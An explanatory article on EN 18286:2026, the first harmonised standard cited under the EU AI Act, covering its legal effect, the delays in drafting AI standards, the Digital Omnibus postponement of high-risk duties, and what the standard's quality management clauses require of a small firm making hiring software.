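# The first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act (EN 18286)

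## What did the European Commission publish in October 2026?

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a reference to EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal of the European Union, where EU laws and official notices appear. EN 18286 is a European standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. This listing made it the first harmonised standard to take legal effect under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

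A harmonised standard is a European standard that recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority can show otherwise. The presumption applies only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a step usually called citation.

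### The decision and its annex

The Commission acted through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which it adopted on 12 October and published two days later. Article 1 is the provision by which it publishes the references in the annex, and the annex has a single entry, with the number and title of the standard: EN 18286:2026, "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The timing is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons that come before the articles of an EU act. Under recital 6 the presumption of conformity starts on the day the reference appears in the Official Journal. So 14 October is the date that matters to a company, whatever day the Commission adopted the decision or its press office got round to it. (The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera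 norma armonizada* (2026), a report on a Spanish engineering portal.)

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the standard as "in force" in all 27 member states since 14 October. That label is slightly misleading because the standard is voluntary. The decision came into force that day, and with it the legal benefit of following the standard.

In November the Commission announced another "first" standard, which is easy to confuse with EN 18286. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* concerns a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements and is unrelated to the AI Act.

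In the Official Journal of 14 October 2026, the Commission published the reference to EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems, but not its text. The text belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the two private European standards bodies that the Commission had asked to write the AI Act's standards. Their national members sell copies of it.

This is an odd arrangement for a document with legal effect. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission discussed the judgment and accepted that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. But it said a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference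 appears in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes of meetings can stay confidential. By that reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law, and subject to disclosure, on 14 October.

The official abstract is free to read on *Artificial intelligence*, a page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. According to the abstract, the standard gives requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service.

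CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first building blocks. This is more accurate than the notice's promotional claim that "This standard changes everything", because the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas and EN 18286 covers one of them, quality management.

### The law that the standard supports

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act kept its basic design, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm.

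The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, in which someone rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated settings. High-risk AI systems are in the next tier. They are legal but subject to the strictest of the remaining rules. Another group has only transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, mostly alone.

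General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, fall outside these risk levels. The Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models. EN 18286 belongs to the high-risk part of the Act.

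An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that examines medical scans for tumours and is sold as a medical device would normally qualify.

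A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and names particular uses within each. Software that ranks job applicants is clearly covered. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that only sorts applications into folders would probably be exempt, but one that builds profiles of the applicants would not.

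Whether Articles 9 to 15 apply therefore depends on more than the technology. The same language model could be used in a high-risk hiring tool and in a program that suggests recipes, and only the provider of the hiring tool would have to comply with those articles.

"Provider" is the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that the system has to meet:

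- Article 9, risk management: identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data governance: use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: set down before the sale how the system works and how it meets the Act.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
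- Article 13, transparency: give the organisations that will use the system clear enough instructions to interpret its output.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can supervise it, overrule it and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach a suitable level of each and hold it.

Article 17, by contrast, is about the company. It requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system (QMS), meaning the documented policies, procedures and responsibilities that an organisation uses to make sure its work meets set requirements. The article has thirteen headings, which include a strategy for complying with the Act, design control, testing, data management, the reporting of serious incidents and a framework that sets out who is accountable for what. How elaborate the QMS must be depends partly on the size of the company.

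Under Article 10, the hiring tool's provider must examine whether the training data could lead the software to score women lower. Article 17 also requires the provider to set out in writing who carries out that examination, what procedure they follow, who signs off the result, and what happens when an engineer later retrains the model. A company could in principle satisfy Article 10 once through luck or one diligent employee, and the quality management system is there so that compliance doesn't depend on either. EN 18286 covers this organisational duty, and its clauses turn Article 17's headings into requirements that an auditor can check.

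### Why the EU leaves the detail to standards

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or test method. It doesn't say, for example, how accurate software that ranks job applicants must be. The legislators left these details out on purpose, following a division of labour that the EU has used for products since 1985.

Before 1985 the European Community tried to write technical detail into its laws. A 1974 directive, for example, deals with the rear-view mirrors of tractors. Ministers had to agree unanimously on such texts, which took years, and the technology had often moved on by the time they finished. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, legislators set only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and left the technical means to harmonised standards. One essential requirement in EU toy law is that small parts must not choke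 a young child. The standard for toys describes a cylinder roughly the size of a child's throat, and a part that fits inside it fails the test.

The standard stays voluntary, which is essential to the scheme. A toy maker with a better way of showing that its parts are safe may use it, but must then convince the authorities without the presumption of conformity that a competitor gets by following the cited standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this presumption as shifting the burden of proof to the public authorities. Most companies would rather follow a standard than argue with a regulator, so a voluntary standard can shape a whole industry.

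The AI Act applies this method to requirements that are harder to standardise than those for toys or lifts. They protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no simple physical test for discrimination. People disagree about whether committees of technical experts should fill in the details of such rules, but even cautious observers see some use in the method. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, give technical standards an important role in encouraging good practice in AI governance. The difficulty is milder for EN 18286 than it will be for some later standards, because standards bodies have long experience with quality management, and a procedure for checking data for bias is easier to standardise than the amount of bias a society should accept.

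On 7 October 2026, a week before the citation, EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the Commission had also proposed making European standardisation faster and giving smaller companies more say in it.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request lists the standards the Commission wants, the legal provisions each should support and a deadline. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the final law. The requested standards cover ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment,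 the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months on their progress, including how well they have involved small companies and civil society.

For AI, a joint technical committee called JTC 21 then drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, almost two years before the first request arrived. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers, explain what the law means and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. They can still influence it by warning the experts early that a draft is likely to be rejected. For example, in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found several problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail.

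Once the committee has a complete draft, the national standards bodies circulate it for public enquiry, and anyone with an interest may comment. EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act's standards to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Commission page. Ruth Prickett of the trade publication Compliance Week told compliance managers at the time to expect the final version by the end of 2026, but it came some months earlier.

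After the enquiry, the committee revises the text in response to the comments. The national bodies usually vote twice on whether to approve a standard, first at the enquiry and then in a formal vote on the final text. The formal vote can be skipped if the first vote is positive, an option that CEN and CENELEC made available for the delayed AI standards in October 2025. Once approved, the document becomes a European Standard, or "EN", and the standards bodies publish it.

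The Commission now has to decide whether the standard meets the law's requirements. Its assessors use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the standard must not reinterpret the law. The Commission hires outside consultants to do this for many other laws, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, which oversees the Act, with help from its in-house research centre.

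One criterion on the checklist fits EN 18286 poorly. Under this criterion, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company and its competence or resources. But a quality management standard can hardly avoid setting requirements for a company, because Article 17 itself places the duty on the company. The Commission evidently did not regard this as an obstacle, which seems sensible. The mismatch is a small sign that the checklist was designed for physical products.

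If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts an implementing decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. It used to publish these references in the C series, which contains notices and communications. It moved them to the L series, which contains legislation, after a 2016 Court of Justice judgment stressed its responsibility for what it cites. A harmonised standard for the AI Act has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, and companies can use it to see how far the presumption of conformity extends.

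A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Four dates that are easy to mix up

Between July 2026 and January 2027 EN 18286 reaches four separate milestones, and news reports have attached the word "first" to several of them.

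Approval came first. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, while CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts the approval in June. Most likely, the national bodies' vote went through in June and 12 July is the formal date of approval. Either way, approval was an internal step by the standards bodies that fixed the text but gave companies no legal benefit.

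CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July, and companies could then buy it and start work. The two bodies already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which was partly justified because they had written it for that law at the Commission's request. But for another eleven weeks, a company that followed every clause would have had no presumption of conformity. It would also have taken a small risk, because the Commission could still have declined to cite the standard or cited it with restrictions.

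The third date is the citation of 14 October, with the effects already described.

The last is a deadline in January 2027, which binds the national standards bodies rather than companies. CEN and CENELEC do not sell standards to the public. Each national member must adopt a new European Standard unchanged as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The Estonian body EVS was already presenting its edition, EVS-EN 18286:2026, by late August. Companies in different member states will work from the same requirements under different national labels. They do not need to wait for January, because the presumption of conformity comes from the citation and applies across the EU.

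Neither company is in a great hurry, because the duty to have a quality management system was not yet binding on 14 October 2026. Under the July amendments, it applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first providers who will need the presumption therefore have more than a year to build a system that qualifies for it.

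## Why did the standard come late, and how did the delay change the AI Act's dates?

Under the AI Act as it stood in 2024, the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including the quality management system of Article 17, would have started on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 on 30 July 2026. A postponement of the duties had taken effect on 27 July, and the EU's legislators gave missing standards as one of their main reasons for it. Without the postponement, providers would have had three days to put the standard into practice, and would then have waited another ten weeks for its citation.

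### Two missed deadlines

The standards bodies set up JTC 21 in June 2021, within months of the Commission's proposal for the Act. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, asked for the standards by April 2025. But the final text of the Act appeared only in July 2024, so for 14 of those 23 months the experts had no settled law to write standards for.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". By April 2025 they were saying that the work "will extend into 2026", in a statement that Euronews (2025) reported two weeks before the first deadline.

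The Commission's answer was a new deadline that nobody could have met. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the first request, it asked for everything by 31 August 2025. That left ten weeks for work that the standards bodies had publicly said would take until the next year. The Commission probably didn't expect them to succeed. It kept the request valid until 28 February 2027, a year and a half past the deadline, and told CEN and CENELEC to report promptly if they needed more time. It also ordered progress reports every three months. (In its reply to the European Ombudsman the Commission still gave the interval as six.)

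They missed the August deadline too. A month later the JTC 21 secretariat briefed national officials in Brussels. Its slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, whereas the decision gives August 2025. The difference may be a slip, but August 2026 was the date that mattered in practice, because the first high-risk duties were due to begin then.

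### What the Commission found in February 2025

The European Commission already saw problems in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, when its officials reviewed all the drafts using the checklist they would later use to decide on citation. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it names three main problems: the level of detail of the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

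The Commission doesn't explain whether the requirements were too general or too specific, but either problem could cause a draft to fail. For example, a clause requiring providers to test their systems "appropriately" adds nothing to the Act, and one prescribing a test for image recognition is useless to the maker of a hiring tool.

The problem of fit arises because one law is split among many documents. For example, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, partly available from the online standards shop iTeh, has an annex on its relationship to the other harmonised standards. For more on fundamental rights, the draft refers readers to the risk management standard, which was then only a working draft. JTC 21 has a separate group, the Technical Coherence Forum, to look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions between the texts.

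At the end of 2025, the committee was still settling basic questions of scope, such as which organisations the risk management standard should apply to.

The Commission says the review taught the experts what it expected and gave its own staff practice. That is probably true, but the review came 21 months after the request. Commission officials had been attending JTC 21's meetings all along, and a full check would have helped more in 2024, when there was still time to change the approach. The Commission also ruled out using the existing international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, which would have saved time, so JTC 21 had to write its own.

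### Whose fault was the delay?

In the September 2025 briefing, the JTC 21 secretariat said the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind. It added that building consensus among businesses, researchers, consumer groups and others took time, and that the subject had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard.

At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission's representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, runs the newsletter's secretariat, and a JTC 21 task group reviews its contents. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but even a large committee can have few members who understand all three of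 machine learning, EU product law and standards drafting.

The procedure for handling comments also slows consensus. When an expert comments on a draft, the editor proposes a response. An expert who is unhappy with the response can ask the group to reconsider it, and the group then has to discuss the point. In late 2025, the working group was dealing with more than 400 such requests for the risk management standard alone.

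Neither explanation covers the Commission's part in the delay. It set the first deadline before the Act was final, and it took almost a year after the Act's publication to issue a request that matched the text. Some of this was unavoidable, because waiting for the final Act before starting any work would have been worse. Still, the shortage of expertise seems to explain only part of the delay.

### The attempt to speed things up

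From September 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened administrative processing, added resources and asked their national members for better comments. On 30 September their technical board, which oversees the programme of standards, put new AI projects on hold unless they were directly linked to the Commission's request. The hold was to last until the requested drafts had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments.

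CEN and CENELEC took the contentious steps two weeks later. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would see the drafts only afterwards, for information and final comments. The boards also made the formal vote optional for drafts that passed their public enquiry.

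Several of the key people involved opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025), and ETUC's November 2025 newsletter mentions concerns among experts in the working groups. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up a plan to carry out the decisions, which was meant to take those concerns into account.

The objections were understandable. The EU gives these documents legal weight partly because anyone with a stake is supposed to be able to help shape them, and a small drafting group weakens that claim. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that every draft would still go through the working groups and a public enquiry. This is a fair defence of the small groups. Skipping the formal vote is harder to defend, because the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of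 the standard. The Commission could have ended up citing a text with known faults that had not yet been corrected.

At the Copenhagen meeting, JTC 21 then adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, and the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, when the experts can still rewrite the text fairly easily. This early assessment may well be the most useful change of all, because finding serious problems after a final vote would be much worse. When the Commission examined the cybersecurity draft that autumn, it found so much to improve that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

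### EN 18286 fails its first vote

The quality management standard was ahead of the others. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting where they adopted the fast-track measures. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

To pass, the draft needed support from enough national members, and those members had to represent a large enough share of the population. It missed both thresholds, according to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026, and drew 1,288 comments.

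The draft could win unanimous support in the working group in October and still lose the enquiry vote in January because different people voted. The working group consists of experts who have argued over the text for years and made their compromises. In the enquiry, each national standards body consults its own circle, including many people who are reading the document for the first time. The reasons for the negative votes are hard to establish because work on unfinished standards is confidential.

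Because of this result, EN 18286 could not use the new shortcut. The project editor prepared a response to every comment, and the experts met in London from 2 to 6 March to go through the requests for reconsideration. The revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Danish Standards, the national body that runs JTC 21's secretariat, confirms that the standard passed.

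The October draft covered the definition, implementation, maintenance and "improvement" of a quality management system, and was for organisations that provide AI systems. The final abstract drops "improvement" from the scope and adds that the standard is primarily for those who market high-risk systems or put them into service. Both changes bring the scope closer to Article 17, which applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

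The failed vote probably delayed the standard by a few months, but it also meant the experts had to answer the 1,288 comments before publication. If the vote had narrowly passed in January, the shortcut would have let them leave those comments for a second edition.

### How the delay reached the law

Pressure for a pause grew while the experts were drafting. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and complained that the Act would take effect without common standards. In July the heads of more than forty large European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period.

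On 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement after all, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main reasons were that harmonised standards and guidance were missing and that member states were late in designating the authorities and outside assessors that the Act relies on. Once designated, these assessors are called notified bodies, and they carry out the conformity assessment for some high-risk systems.

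The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support for companies. Once it adopted a decision confirming that enough support existed, the rules would apply six months later for the uses in Annex III and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If no decision came in time, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

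If the Commission had declared in January 2027 that companies had what they needed, providers of hiring tools would have had to comply from July 2027. Without a declaration, they would have had until December 2027.

The scheme had some logic, because it would have delayed the law only for as long as the standards took. But it had obvious weaknesses. A company planning its budget in 2026 could not have known when its duties would begin, and might have had only six months' notice. It was also unclear how much support would be enough. The Commission counted its own guidelines as support, so it could in principle have started the countdown to those duties before citing a single standard. It could also have kept waiting for the last of ten areas.

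Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but dropped the mechanism that would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't discuss the Commission's idea directly, but it refers to legal certainty, the need to avoid further delays, the time providers need to adapt, and keeping a gap between the two groups of systems, as in the original Act. Fixed dates serve all of these aims, and companies know them in advance. Because the rules can no longer start early, the adopted law gives companies at least as much time as the Commission had proposed, and possibly more.

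Sources differ on when the European Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026 for both. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

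The regulation entered into force six days before the old deadline. Legislators had shortened the usual waiting period after publication so that it would take effect in time. Had it entered into force a week later, the duties for Annex III systems would already have been binding, with no cited standard to help companies meet them. Because the change came so late, careful companies spent the first half of 2026 preparing for a deadline that was still law but that almost everyone expected to be moved.

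### The new timetable

The postponement applies only to the high-risk rules. The rest of the Act has largely kept to its schedule, though the Digital Omnibus made a few additions.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, notified bodies and governance; most rules on penalties |
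| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties; authorities begin to enforce the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision |
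| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

Everything in the first four rows had taken effect by early December 2026. So the transparency duties for chatbots apply, and nobody may market a "nudification" app. But the Act does not yet require the provider of software that ranks job applicants to have a risk management process, representative training data or a quality management system.

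This timetable now only partly applies to AI in machinery, which the legislators moved to the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### Was the postponement justified?

The companies that had asked for a pause argued mainly that, without standards, each provider would have to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and then hope that the authorities agreed. Authorities in different member states might have given different answers. By November 2025 the French and German governments were also calling for a delay, of twelve months.

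Opponents could reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, that the Act can work without them, and that companies had known their duties since the summer of 2024. This argument has some force for quality management, because Article 17 lists what the system must contain and many companies already have something similar for other purposes. It is much weaker for accuracy or bias, where the Act gives companies very little guidance. It also doesn't solve the other half of the problem, because a provider that needs a certificate from a notified body can't get one if its government hasn't designated any.

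A better objection is that the Commission could have written the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt such rules, called common specifications, when suitable harmonised standards are lacking. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. With common specifications, legislators would in theory not have needed to change the law. But it is doubtful that the Commission could have produced them by August 2026, because it would have needed the same scarce experts and had learned from its own review how hard the drafting was.

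The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but that figure is of limited use in the argument over dates because it covers the whole package, including lighter paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for a measure that delays the core of the Act by more than a year, since the obvious options were a shorter delay, a delay for some duties only, or no delay.

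Critics were mainly concerned about the people the Act is meant to protect. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions attacked the Commission's digital package as a rollback of fundamental rights, and some Social Democrat and Green members of the European Parliament also objected. The EU's data protection authorities, whom the legislators consulted, were more measured in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, which expressed concern about the effect on fundamental rights and asked for the delay to be as short as possible.

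The Commission answered that the proposal would not change the effect on fundamental rights, because it left the scope and content of the requirements alone. The Commission was right about the requirements but didn't account for the delay. Article 10 will not protect someone whom a biased hiring tool rejects in early 2027, though it would have under the old dates. EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they mostly help after the harm has happened, while the Act's high-risk rules are supposed to make providers look for bias before they sell the product.

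The delay also gives providers sixteen more months to release Annex III systems that can remain exempt after the high-risk rules start. Those rules generally don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39, the provider needs to have lawfully sold only one unit before then for later units of the same type and model to be exempt. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling it unchanged for years without setting up the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

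Defenders of the rule can point out that software changes often, and that a significant change makes a system subject to all the duties. How much this helps depends on what counts as "significant", and a provider with an exempt product has a good reason to keep its updates small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

On balance, the case for some postponement was strong by the summer of 2026, if only because companies had nothing to work from but the text of the Act. But the critics have the better argument on the exemption for existing products. The legislators could have delayed the start of the duties and kept the cut-off for older systems at August 2026, which would have given companies time without exempting more systems.

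A last worry was that if the law is delayed whenever standards are late, companies that would rather not have the law benefit from slow standards. Some of those companies have experts on the standards committees. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work, and the Commission's original mechanism would have created a much stronger incentive to do so than fixed dates do. But fixed dates remove that incentive only if people believe the dates will hold. The legislators have told the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support in place "in due time". If most of the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies will ask for another delay and can cite this one as a precedent.

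## What does EN 18286 require a company to do?

Suppose that a firm of 40 people wants to launch software in 2028 that ranks job applicants. Employers upload the applications they receive, and the software returns them in order, with the most promising at the top. This is a high-risk use, so the firm must have a quality management system before its first sale. Article 17(1) of the AI Act lists what that system must contain at the least:

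- (a) a strategy for complying with the Act, including the conformity assessment and the handling of later modifications;
- (b) methods for designing the AI system and checking the design;
- (c) methods for developing it and controlling the quality of the work;
- (d) tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them;
- (e) the standards and other technical specifications the company will apply, and what it will do where harmonised standards fall short;
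- (f) procedures for handling data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention;
- (g) the risk management system that Article 9 requires;
- (h) monitoring of the AI system after the sale;
- (i) procedures for reporting serious incidents;
- (j) communication with authorities, notified bodies, customers and others;
- (k) record-keeping;
- (l) resources, including measures to secure supplies;
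- (m) an accountability framework, which sets out what management and staff are responsible for under all the other points.

Point (d) requires the firm to have test procedures, but not to decide in advance which results would count as a failure. EN 18286 fills gaps like this. Its testing clause requires the firm's test plan to include limits for accepting the results.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

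The clause numbers and requirements below come mainly from the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which the Greek standards body, ELOT, has published in full on its website. The final text is available only for purchase, so public knowledge of the individual clauses also comes mainly from the draft. The experts revised that draft before the final vote, so a company that wants the presumption of conformity should work from the final edition, which the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), sells for €32.24.

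A few of the changes are public. One removed "improvement" from the scope. In the draft, clause 4.1 required providers to improve the system continually, but clause 10.3 only recommended it.

According to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a set of slides by three certification specialists at BSI, the British standards body (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), the final draft also has a note that narrows "provider" to providers of high-risk AI systems. The October draft used the Act's general definition, which also covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The slides refer to clauses 7.4, 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, none of which existed in October, so the clauses have evidently been renumbered.

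The final text seems to cover the same subjects as the draft. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* lists much the same ones for the final text, from the compliance strategy to serious incidents. But it still mentions "improving" the system, which suggests that part of the summary was based on the draft.

### Quality means compliance

The draft defines quality as the characteristics of an object that fulfil "regulatory requirements", which include at least those of the AI Act. According to a note, quality includes the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights that those rules require. This differs from the everyday sense of a quality product as one that customers are happy with. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people who are unfamiliar with quality management for regulatory purposes.

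The definition matters to the hiring firm because its customers are employers, while the people its software can harm are applicants. If the software finds, in seconds, the kind of people an employer has always hired, but does so by ranking older applicants lower, it is of poor quality under EN 18286, even if the employer is delighted and the software sells well. Naderi and colleagues write that the affected person becomes "part of the quality equation".

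This idea of quality has drawbacks. It is only as clear as the Act, which is vague about accuracy and bias. It also means little for a company without high-risk systems, which has few duties under the Act. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess such a company against about 47% of the clauses as they stand and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% would lose their content. This estimate is fairly candid, since BSI sells certification and would gain from a wider market.

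### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Standards use four verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. To conform to EN 18286, a company has to meet every "shall" requirement that applies to it, but it doesn't have to follow the rest.

The hiring firm shall document its test plans. It should have processes for identifying and reducing the environmental impact of its software. It may outsource roles to another company, but it stays responsible for the work. It can also set up a channel for staff to report concerns about an AI system.

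The "can" in that last provision is surprisingly weak. An engineer who notices that the software treats older applicants unfairly, and whose manager doesn't want to hear about it, needs another way to report the problem. The draft describes in detail what a good channel should offer, including anonymity and protection from reprisals, but a firm with no channel would still conform. EU whistleblower law generally requires internal channels only in firms with 50 or more workers, so a firm of 40 may well not have one.

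### Clauses 4 to 7: the organisation

Naderi and colleagues divide the standard into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 apply to the organisation, which can meet them once for all its AI systems. Clauses 8 and 9 apply to each AI system, so a firm with three high-risk products needs three sets of evidence. The division is approximate because some procedures in clause 9, such as the one for choosing suppliers, can be used for every product.

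A law firm's guide, CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, lists the records that authorities will expect to see. For the hiring firm, they might look like this:

| Document | Clause in the draft | Applies to | Who signs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of applicable rules; scope of the system | 4.2, 4.3 | Organisation | Quality manager |
| Compliance strategy | 4.4 | Organisation | Managing director |
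| Quality policy and objectives | 5.2, 6.2 | Organisation | Managing director |
| Roles and responsibilities | 5.3 | Organisation | Managing director |
| Training and competence records | 7.2 | Organisation | Quality manager |
| Risk management file | 8.1 | Ranking software | Head of product |
| Requirements and specifications | 8.3 | Ranking software | Head of engineering |
| Test plans and results | 8.4 | Ranking software | Quality manager |
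| Data management procedures | 8.5 | Ranking software | Head of engineering |
| Technical documentation; instructions for use | 8.7 | Ranking software | Head of product |
| Supplier evaluations | 9.2 | Both | Quality manager |
| Change log; monitoring plan | 9.3, 9.4 | Ranking software | Quality manager |
| Serious incident files | 9.5 | Ranking software | Managing director |
| Review records | 10.2 | Organisation | Managing director |

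The firm chose to require most of these signatures itself. The draft reserves the quality policy for top management and requires one specific role to be accountable for approving measures against risks. It does not prohibit the engineer who trained a model from also approving its release, but the firm gives that decision to the quality manager, who has less reason to favour the model.

Under clause 4, the firm first lists the rules its software must meet. The AI Act is the minimum, and for hiring software, EU law on discrimination and data protection matters too. The firm then decides which products its quality management system covers. It includes the ranking software and leaves out a small tool for booking interviews, which isn't high-risk.

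The compliance strategy is the most important document at this stage. For each of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the firm chooses how to show that it complies. It can use harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications, other standards or a solution of its own. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the software meets the requirement. If the Commission cites no further standards before the launch, the firm will have to do this for all seven articles.

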